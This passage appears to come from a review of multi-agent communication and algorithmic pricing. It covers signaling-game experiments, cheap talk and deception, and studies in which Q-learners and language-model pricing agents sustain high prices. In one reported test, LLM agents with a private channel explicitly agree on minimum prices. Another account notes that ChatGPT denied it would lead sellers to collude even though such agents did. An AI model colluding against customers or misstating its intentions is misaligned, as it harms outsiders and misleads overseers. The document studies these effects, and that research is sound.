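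Resembling human language doesn't make a code readable either. Boldt and Mortensen searched for languages that would best prepare a language model to learn human ones, and found that vocabularies of thousands of words worked better than the few dozen typical of earlier work. Their measure concerns statistical patterns, which a language can have without anyone knowing what its words mean.

### Successful misunderstandings

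Agents that exchange signals and always succeed may still not understand each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put two agents in separate rooms and had them take turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green light and sent a signal. The receiver then opened or closed a switch. Each combination of light and action earned both agents either 1 or −1, but the agents didn't know which combinations earned 1, and the sender never saw what the receiver did.

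Suppose red requires "open" and green requires "close". The agents can settle on this arrangement:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | Does on hearing X | Does on hearing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | X | Y | Close | Open |
| **Agent 2** | Y | X | Open | Close |

The two agents succeed every time. When agent 1 sees red, it sends X and agent 2 opens the switch. But if agent 1 had received X itself, it would have closed the switch. If it assumed that both agents read X the same way, it would wrongly conclude that red requires "close".

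In 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, pairs of agents reached the maximum reward. Yet in about half of the final rounds, the receiver responded to the signal differently from how the sender would have. When a third agent joined, the average reward after another 10,000 rounds was only 0.80, and the groups that had trouble were those whose original pair had used signals differently. For example, if agent 1 uses X for red and agent 2 uses it for green, a newcomer that receives X can't respond correctly to both.

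Three agents that all interacted from the start avoided the misunderstandings seen in pairs. Agent 3 can understand agents 1 and 2 only if they send the same signals. The same is true for every other pair of senders, so all three end up with one code. They earned a reward of 0.99, and did so again after a fourth agent joined. Having three agents wasn't enough by itself, though. When two of the three never interacted during training, misunderstandings were as common as in pairs, and the reward fell to 0.71 once those two met.

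These agents are an extreme case because they shared no observations except the signal and the reward. If they could see one another's actions, they could notice the mismatch. Still, the experiment shows that agents can score perfectly with familiar partners without agreeing on what the signals mean, just as Hanabi teams whose codes work perfectly among themselves can fail with strangers.

### Memory and the languages that language models invent

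Language-model agents can invent a code without any change to their weights, so the code depends on what they remember. In July 2026, Talebirad and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents running GPT-5.4-mini. They used eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In each of 200 rounds, the sender described one of four objects using meaningless letters, the receiver guessed which it was, and both agents then saw the answer. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

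All agents saw their 20 most recent rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote every round. The table shows accuracy over the final 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | Letters available, message length | Last 20 rounds only | With a notebook | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2, 3 | 54% | 54% | 8 |
| 25 | 5, 2 | 75% | 87% | 3 |
| 27 | 3, 3 | 66% | 65% | 3 |
| 64 | 4, 3 | 58% | 76% | 3 |

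Limiting agents to eight messages for eight objects did not force them into an efficient code. If two objects got the same message early on, the agents could separate them only by both adopting an unused message for one of them, and they rarely did. Longer messages also seem harder to agree on, since 25 two-letter messages worked much better than 27 three-letter ones.

Notebooks helped most when there were many messages. In single runs with 64 messages, agents without a notebook did no better when shown 40 past rounds instead of 20. A pair with notebooks reached 94% with only ten. But notebooks also caused trouble, because senders sometimes gave an old message a new meaning, which made what the receiver had learned useless.

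Other designs, tested with 27 messages, show that more memory isn't always better. Agents with a list of ten entries that they could edit one at a time reached 53%, as outdated entries piled up. Adding a note for general rules lowered this to 46%, because the note just repeated the instructions. Pairs that could read a public table of successful messages did best, at 83%, but the environment compiled the table, which is a form of central coordination.

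Agents without a notebook had the most compositional codes at this size, yet three quarters of their objects shared a message with another object. Receivers could manage with these ambiguous messages because they only had to choose among four objects. In one run with 25 messages, the pair reached 88% even though the sender used its notebook to record a meaning for each letter, such as "red" or "circle", while the receiver kept a list of whole messages.

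The study used one model and few runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The senders also had instructions to develop a consistent code, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent one unprompted.

### Changing a code without losing it

Once agents share a code, a sender that changes it on its own is no longer understood. Honeybees must have solved this problem at some point. Species with horizontal combs dance in the direction of food. Bees on a vertical comb can't point toward the food, so they use "up" to represent the direction of the sun and dance at an angle from vertical that matches the angle between the sun and the food.

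Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, simulated 60 colonies of bee-like agents. The agents evolved rather than learned. Colonies that gathered more food left more offspring, which inherited their traits with small random changes. Direct pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find. When food was very scarce, too few bees found any to report. As with the 90% state, signals were of little use when food was plentiful, because receivers could do well without them by searching at random.

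Chrupała then gave colonies with more vertical combs an extra benefit. At the best settings, 95 of 100 runs switched to the gravity code in one version of the model and 90 in another, without a collapse in foraging. Bees could mix the two codes, so senders and receivers could shift gradually and still partly understand each other. Chrupała notes that an all-or-nothing switch would have been harder. Chrupała also found the best settings by deliberately searching for favourable conditions, and about a third of the settings tried produced no complete switch in ten runs.

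### Cheap talk and deception

So far, both agents have wanted the receiver to know the truth. When their interests conflict, the sender may gain by misleading the receiver. Economists call communication "cheap talk" if messages are free to send, commit nobody to anything and can't be checked.

In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) analyse a case in which the state is "high" 40% of the time and "low" otherwise. The receiver earns 1 for matching the state. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver chooses "high". If the receiver chooses "low", the sender earns 0.8 in the low state and nothing in the high state.

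| Behaviour | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is honest and the receiver trusts it | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The sender always signals "high" and the receiver trusts it | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The receiver ignores the signal and chooses "low" | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Honest signaling is best for the pair, but the sender gains by lying to a receiver that trusts it. The receiver then does better by ignoring the signal, which leaves both worse off than honesty would, so the signal carries no information in any equilibrium.

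Agents don't always reach an equilibrium. In a small simulated population where successful strategies spread and new ones rarely appear, agents signalled honestly 57% of the time. Agents switch from honesty to lying less often than from ignoring signals to honesty, because the switch to lying brings the sender only a small gain, while the switch to honesty brings large gains. This effect fades as the population grows.

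A smaller conflict can leave some information intact. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* gives begging chicks and job applicants as examples of senders that may want to signal "a little more" than the truth. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the consequences in 1982. Suppose the state is a random number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose that number, and the sender wants the choice to be higher by b. An equilibrium with N distinct messages exists only if

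2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the sender can use at most two messages, one for numbers below 0.3 and one for those above. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to respond with 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to exaggerate. It would have a reason if it could report the number more precisely. With b = 0.01, up to seven messages are possible, and with b at 0.25 or above, the messages convey no information.

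Talk can also stay honest if lying is penalized. In the game of high and low states, an agent gains 0.2 by falsely signalling "high" in the low state, so a penalty above 0.2 for doing so would remove the incentive to lie, though the signals would then no longer be cheap talk.

### Does talk help in a dilemma?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, promises shouldn't change anything. If an agent promises to cooperate and its partner believes it and cooperates, the agent gets 5 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it.

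Talk is more likely to help agents cooperate in the stag hunt. A hunter does best by going for the stag if it expects its partner to do the same, so a hunter that promises to go for the stag has reason to keep its promise if its partner believes it. The promise is still weak evidence of what the hunter intends, because a hunter that plans to catch a hare would make the same promise. With the payoffs used earlier, that hunter gets 3 if its partner goes for the stag and only 2 otherwise.

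Huttegger and colleagues report simulations in which agents exchanged free, initially meaningless signals before playing. In the stag hunt, signals increased the time that populations spent cooperating, and having more signals increased it further. In the prisoner's dilemma, small populations with many signals could spend most of their time cooperating, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Cooperators can use a new signal to recognise each other until defectors start using it too. With more signals available, cooperators are more likely to find one that defectors don't yet use.

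Promises can be more credible when agents meet again, because a partner can respond to a broken promise. Agents can then communicate to agree on what counts as cooperation and when to punish. Sellers who want to keep prices high need the same kind of agreement.

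## Collusion: when cooperation harms outsiders

Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating. Each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other. Both earn more than they would by competing, but their customers pay higher prices.

Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of outsiders who should have benefited from the members' independence. Rival shops that agree on prices are colluding, because shoppers rely on them to set prices separately. A football team also cooperates at its opponents' expense, but this isn't collusion, because nobody expects its players to act independently.

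### The pricing game

Many experiments on collusion between algorithms use the same simulated market. Two sellers each offer one product, which costs them 1 per unit, and they set their prices at the same time in every round. Demand follows the logit formula:

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)]

Here qᵢ is the share of customers who buy from seller i at price pᵢ, and the 1 in the denominator stands for those who buy nothing. The 2 is the products' quality. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are; if it were smaller, a small price difference would lead more customers to switch sellers. Seller i's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

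Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives a competitive price of about 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93. The table shows what happens when each seller charges one of these two prices. The customers' benefit is how much they value, on average, being able to buy from these sellers instead of going without.

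| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, since each earns more by charging 1.47 than 1.93, whatever the other charges. If both charge 1.93 instead of 1.47, their combined profit rises by a little over 0.2, while customers lose about 0.4.

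As in any repeated dilemma, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation. A seller that cheats for one round earns the most, 0.41, by cutting its price from 1.93 to about 1.66. If its rival would then charge the competitive price forever, the cut isn't worth making when the discount factor is above about 0.4.

Researchers summarise the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

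The profit index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. An average profit of 0.32 gives an index of about 0.85. A price index uses the same scale for prices.

### Three reasons for high prices

A high index doesn't reveal why prices are high. There are at least three possibilities:

| | What keeps prices high | What happens if one seller cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The sellers have promised each other to charge high prices | The others retaliate, as agreed |
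| Tacit collusion | Each seller has learned that rivals punish price cuts | The others retaliate, and the cheater loses |
| Unenforced high prices | The sellers haven't discovered that a cut would pay | Nobody retaliates, and the cheater gains |

Competition law deals mainly with explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that authorities look for communication between sellers because it is hard to prove that high prices result from collusion, and because the pricing rules of people who collude are hidden in their heads. But algorithms can learn to punish price cuts without communicating, and in most jurisdictions a firm breaks no law by adopting such an algorithm on its own. If prices stay high without such punishment, there isn't even a shared understanding for a court to find.

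Competitors that use the same software haven't necessarily made an agreement either. In August 2025, a US appeals court dismissed a claim that Las Vegas hotels had inflated room prices by using the same program. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, a law firm's review, reports that the court wanted other evidence of an agreement. But a New York law of October 2025 bars landlords from relying on software that pools competitors' data, according to Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis*. Such software comes close to being a central coordinator. A rule like this would be harder to apply to separate programs that learn from each other's public prices.

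### Q-learners that punish price cuts

The best-known evidence of tacit collusion between algorithms comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had pairs of independent Q-learners play the pricing game with a discount factor of 0.95. Each agent chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered only the last round. The agents couldn't communicate and knew nothing about demand. They explored at random, but less often over time.

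The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 runs of each. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. For the combination they examined most closely, it was 0.85.

They then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded in the next round by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The first agent also kept its price low in the round when the rival responded, although it had so far seen only the rival's high price, so it seems to have learned to expect retaliation. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. Cheating reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

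The pairs learned to punish temporarily, much as win-stay lose-shift recovers from accidents in the prisoner's dilemma. None learned grim trigger, which exploring agents would have set off constantly.

Calvano and colleagues also tested agents that had no reason to collude. Agents with no memory can't punish anyone, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When agents had memory but a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 0.12 of that.

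Adding sellers made collusion harder but didn't end it. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Pairing trained agents with agents they hadn't trained with disrupted collusion more, dropping the index from 0.85 to about 0.20, much as Hanabi teams fail when they mix players with different codes. The new pairs then learned to collude in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had needed, though at slightly lower profits.

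### Collusion or poor learning?

Agents can also arrive at high prices by mistake. In an experiment that Waltman and Kaymak published in 2008, Q-learners chose how much to produce. They held back output even when they had no memory and cared only about the current round, and they held back more than agents that could have punished each other.

Lee's review describes two sources of such mistakes. One is too little exploration. A low price may earn little in its first few trials because the rival happened to charge even less, and the agent may stop exploring before it finds out that the price usually does well. The other is the learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the price the agent charged. When researchers let agents also estimate what every other price would have earned, prices typically fell to the competitive level.

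In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the forced price cuts were almost never profitable. They would have been if the agents had simply failed to notice that cutting prices pays, so this objection doesn't apply to that experiment. It could still apply to other experiments that report only high prices.

Another objection is that such collusion couldn't happen in a real market. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, point out that the competitors in these simulations use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more. They argue that so much synchronisation would itself suggest a cartel agreement. Learning is also very slow. In one typical setting, the agents of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 rounds to settle down, or 97 years if prices changed every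 hour, though they began to raise prices well before that.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that newer algorithms can converge to collusion faster. Frick used soft actor-critic, which represents prices and their values with neural networks, so each experience also changes the agent's estimates for similar prices. Over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds each, with one run equal to about six years of hourly prices, the average profit index reached about 0.30, and individual runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

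Frick tested each agent in each run by forcing it to cut its price for one round, and 36% of these cuts were unprofitable. In those cases the rival typically cut its price at once, and then both raised their prices gradually. The profitable cuts usually increased profit by only hundredths of a percent over the next 100 rounds.

The 36% has to be read alongside prices, because the share was already 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Sellers have little to gain by undercutting a competitive price, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of collusion only if prices are also high. Frick also found that another algorithm, PPO, reached a profit index above 0.80 in only about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices unconditionally, so it would look like the most successful colluder if judged by the index alone.

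### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Some researchers have suggested that sellers could reach high prices by leaving their rivals out of their calculations. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examined this idea with sellers that repeatedly estimate demand from their past prices and sales. In one of their examples, a seller's average sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

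With no production costs, the competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. Suppose the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together. When both rise by 0.1, each seller loses 0.06 in sales, instead of the 0.1 it would lose by raising its price alone. A seller that looks only at its own price concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are, so it raises the price. If the two prices always moved together exactly, both sellers would calculate that 2.08 was best.

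This mistake disappears if both sellers keep testing random price changes independently. Wu and Zeevi proved that prices then converge to the competitive level. If the experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels, depending on chance.

In mixed markets, sellers that took rivals' prices into account earned more than those that ignored them, and their presence brought prices down to the competitive level. High prices that depend on sellers ignoring their rivals are therefore fragile, because nobody punishes a seller that starts responding to rivals' prices.

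### Testing whether anyone enforces a cartel

Language models make it harder to tell enforced from unenforced prices, because their answers vary at random and a price might have changed even without a rival's cut. In October 2026, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, introduced a test that deals with this:

1. Copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect its future choices.
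2. In the copy, force one agent to cut its price for one round.
3. Let both markets continue, and compare the rival's prices in the two.
4. Compare the cheater's profits over the following rounds to see whether the cut paid.

Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the cheater cuts its price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, its response is 1 per unit of the cut. Even without collusion, a seller that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of a rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the cheater.

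The method works best with models that researchers run themselves. When Tran and Yu copied a market without forcing a cut, these models gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases. Models reached through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23–45%, which makes those results noisier.

They added three kinds of control:

- **Agents that can't collude**, such as a lone trader or an agent that cares only about the current round, show which results arise without any strategy.
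- **Changes of scale** reveal fixed habits. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten leaves the index of any equilibrium unchanged, so if an agent's index moves, it is probably following a rule tied to particular numbers.
- **Known punishers** show whether the test can detect punishment. Q-learners in the pricing game responded by 1.30 per unit, and a language model with instructions to punish responded by 1.72. Cheating lost money in both cases.

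### What training teaches

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, giving each action credit for later profits as well as immediate ones. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it against different opponents, paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, and ran the test. The table shows the first run of each kind.

| Trained against | Price index with a copy | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Does undercutting pay? |
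|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

Playing against a copy of itself, the agent learned to set its price half a unit above its cost, which is close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It ignored its rival's price. When Tran and Yu multiplied prices and costs by ten, it still added only half a unit, so it had learned a fixed markup rather than how to compete.

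An agent trained against tit-for-tat learned that undercutting brings retaliation, so it kept its price high. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut. When two agents trained this way were paired, each charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Fear of retaliation kept each from cutting its price, though neither would have retaliated. A 10% cut would have gained either agent 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. All three training runs gave this result.

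The agent faced **a cheater**, a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. A price war would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds, but the agent learned tit-for-tat instead, matching the rival's last price. Two copies of the agent again charged 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. This time, when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other followed, and both prices stayed lower for many rounds. The copy that cut first lost 0.18 of a round's competitive profit.

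The two kinds of pair had almost the same prices and profits, but only the pairs that had trained against a cheater could enforce their prices, and only weakly. Seven of the nine training runs produced pairs with high prices, and in the other two the copies undercut each other into a price war. Only four of those seven runs produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable in the pairs with high prices, because both agents were charging 2.00, which was above the monopoly price, and a small cut that the rival matched brought both closer to it.

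The language-model agents hardly ever tried a price war against a cheater, so they didn't learn to wage one. In each run, only 5 to 23 of roughly 40,000 responses to cheating were price wars, although an early price war would have earned more than matching the cheater's price. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they discovered it in one of 50 runs.

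Tran and Yu also forced the language model to answer one cheat in ten with a price war, and trained it as if it had chosen that response itself. It learned the price war in all four runs, but in three of them it used the war only in situations like the ones where they had forced it. When two copies settled at 2.00, a price the cheater had never charged, they responded to a cut only by matching it once, and a 10% cut was profitable again.

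In a simulated financial market, the same test found agents that limited their trading without enforcing that restraint on each other. Traders in this market know an asset's value, but large orders move the price against them, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. Some pairs of Qwen3-0.6B agents earned as much as a cartel by ordering exactly the number that their instructions gave as the asset's value. They ordered the same amount when trading alone. Q-learners also held back without responding to each other. Random price movements had made large orders look bad early on, and the agents had stopped trying them, which fits the objection about poor exploration.

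### Models that only receive instructions

Tran and Yu also tested language models that they hadn't trained for the task. These models learned only from the history and notes in their context. Of the nine that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It matched a 10% price cut in full, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising its current profit. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level.

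For most of the other models, high prices came from fixed rules. Changing the currency unit by a factor of ten shifted the price index in six of seven set-ups with open models. None of the models that traded assets punished anyone unless instructed to.

The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and the open models in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When traders running Qwen3-8B could send messages, 79–84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when a partner deviated.

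Correlations can also mislead. When a model's price followed its rival's last price, earlier researchers took this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to care only about the current round, which had no reason to punish.

Their results don't rule out collusion between stronger models. The models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and a one-round cut wouldn't reveal an agent that punishes only persistent cheating.

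### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses detailed records from a national database of petrol prices to compare German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software, which became widely available in 2017. The study relies on this comparison because field researchers can't copy a market or force a firm to cheat.

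The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins for other reasons, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without local competitors saw no such increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The strongest reason to think the software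 weakened competition is that stations without competitors should also have gained if it had merely helped each station understand its customers.

Where all stations had adopted pricing software, they also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This is consistent with punishing rivals for undercutting, although a competitive seller with faster software might also respond sooner. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing.

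Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Another possible explanation is that competing stations used the same program, whose design may have raised prices without separate algorithms learning to collude. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which program each station used, so Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities find out.

Evidence from other markets is harder to interpret. Lee says there is substantial evidence that algorithms raise prices, and cites Musolff's 2022 study of Amazon sellers, in which the sellers' pricing patterns were consistent with tacit collusion. Wu and Zeevi call the empirical evidence on algorithmic collusion sparse. Both assessments can be right, because it is easier to show that prices rose than to show that collusion was the cause.

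Prices might rise even when only one seller has a fast algorithm. WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026) reports on research led by economist Alexander MacKay, in which one firm's quick responses discourage its rivals from competing on price. If a program matches every price cut within minutes, a rival gains few customers by undercutting it and may as well charge more. The German results don't fit this account well, since margins there didn't rise when only some stations in a small market adopted the software.

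## Collusion among language-model agents

Q-learners need more trial and error than most sellers could afford with real prices, but a seller using a language model only has to write instructions.

Language models have learned about competition, cartels and price wars from text, so they don't have to discover by experiment that undercutting may provoke a rival. They can message each other if a channel exists, and competing sellers may use copies of the same model, which tend to make the same choices. These factors could make collusion easier. But a few words in the models' instructions may also change the prices they set, and sellers may find it harder to coordinate if their models or data differ.

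### Two sets of instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents play the two-seller pricing game in 300-round runs. In each round, each agent received its production cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The agents weren't given the demand formula or told that their competitor was a program, and they couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with rivals.

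The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the profitability wording, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with this wording still answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the wording changed what they emphasised without changing their knowledge of how prices affect sales.

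GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2. Asking a model about its intentions is no safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shop owner to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got weaker results. With the profitability wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but the earlier finding that both wordings lead to high prices did not hold.

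### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profitability wording.

The researchers then tested whether such notes affect prices. They reset runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, in a game where the monopoly price is 0.93 above cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The notes influence prices, but the effect is modest, and part of it may come from erasing the agent's original notes.

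There is less evidence that the agents would start a price war. When a rival's price had been 0.10 lower in the previous round, agents with the profitability wording charged about 0.010 less, and agents with the undercutting wording charged about 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment. But by Tran and Yu's standard, the response is too small to count as retaliation, because a seller that only maximised its current profit would charge 0.029 to 0.044 less. Garra found a stronger response with the undercutting wording, the one that led to lower prices. Agents may avoid price cuts because they expect retaliation, even if their rival wouldn't retaliate.

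### With and without a private channel

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents that had identical wholesale costs and each sought its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niche, the kind of communication between sellers that competition authorities look for. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

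With no direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than an agreed minimum price. Competing sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price, so matching suggests collusion only when the shared price is well above the competitive one.

Using the same model doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

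### Is this collusion fragile?

Keppo, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that language models collude much less when sellers differ, as they usually do in real markets. They ran each condition ten times with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two agents told to value future profits, with a discount factor of 0.95, charged an average of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of 1.47.

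When one of the two agents was told to care only about the current round, the average price fell to 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When both were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58, or 7% above the competitive price. In a typical such run, the agent without the data stayed at 1.60 and the other settled just below it, at 1.55.

Theory predicts that missing data will weaken collusion, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. Suppose a seller earns C per round by colluding, D in the round when it undercuts, and N per round once its rival has noticed and both compete forever. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, colluding pays only if

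γ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

In the pricing game, an agent earns a profit of 0.37 per period by undercutting a colluding rival, 0.34 when both collude and 0.22 when both compete. To sustain collusion, the discount factor must be at least 0.2 if the rival always notices undercutting, and at least 0.5 if it notices a quarter of the time. If the rival never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

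Other differences had mixed effects. Pairing the model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version left the price 21% above the competitive level, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. When the model faced a Q-learner, the price was only 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they measured all three against 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. The demand formula gives lower competitive prices for larger groups:

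| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but prices stayed well above the competitive level. The figure for five sellers may be too low, because those runs never settled and the researchers used the lowest price in the final round.

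A check with GPT-5-mini also makes the collusion look less fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. Differences between the agents again lowered the price, to 2.00 (36% above) with unequal patience and 2.09 (42% above) with unequal data. But 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that each seller would earn only about 0.24 per round, hardly more than the 0.22 from competing. At 2.00 or 2.09 each would earn more than 0.3, so the differences probably increased the sellers' profits.

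### Mixed models and different set-ups

Two studies from October 2026 tested other kinds of difference. Lee put the cheapest models from four companies into a market with four sellers, using a shortened form of the profitability wording. The agents couldn't communicate. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The results included:

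| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, but the difference was not significant. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The GPT sellers' index was negative because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers, not because they competed.

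Opening prices explain much of this. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both rarely changed their prices after about 30 rounds, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts and Claude to only 18%, so these high prices seem to have been largely unenforced.

Gemini led the price increases, but DeepSeek profited more from them. DeepSeek charged about 1.79 to Gemini's 1.85 and took more of the customers. Lee points out that this creates a difficulty for courts, which might hold the price leader responsible although it gained least.

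Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly kept the model the same and changed how sellers used it. In one market the products were identical, so the cheapest seller got every customer. Agents that chose a price every round from a full record of past prices, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, still kept prices high, and customers got 15% of the total gains from trade. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices, and the probability of charging each, for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Their prices fell close to the competitive level, and customers got 95% of the gains.

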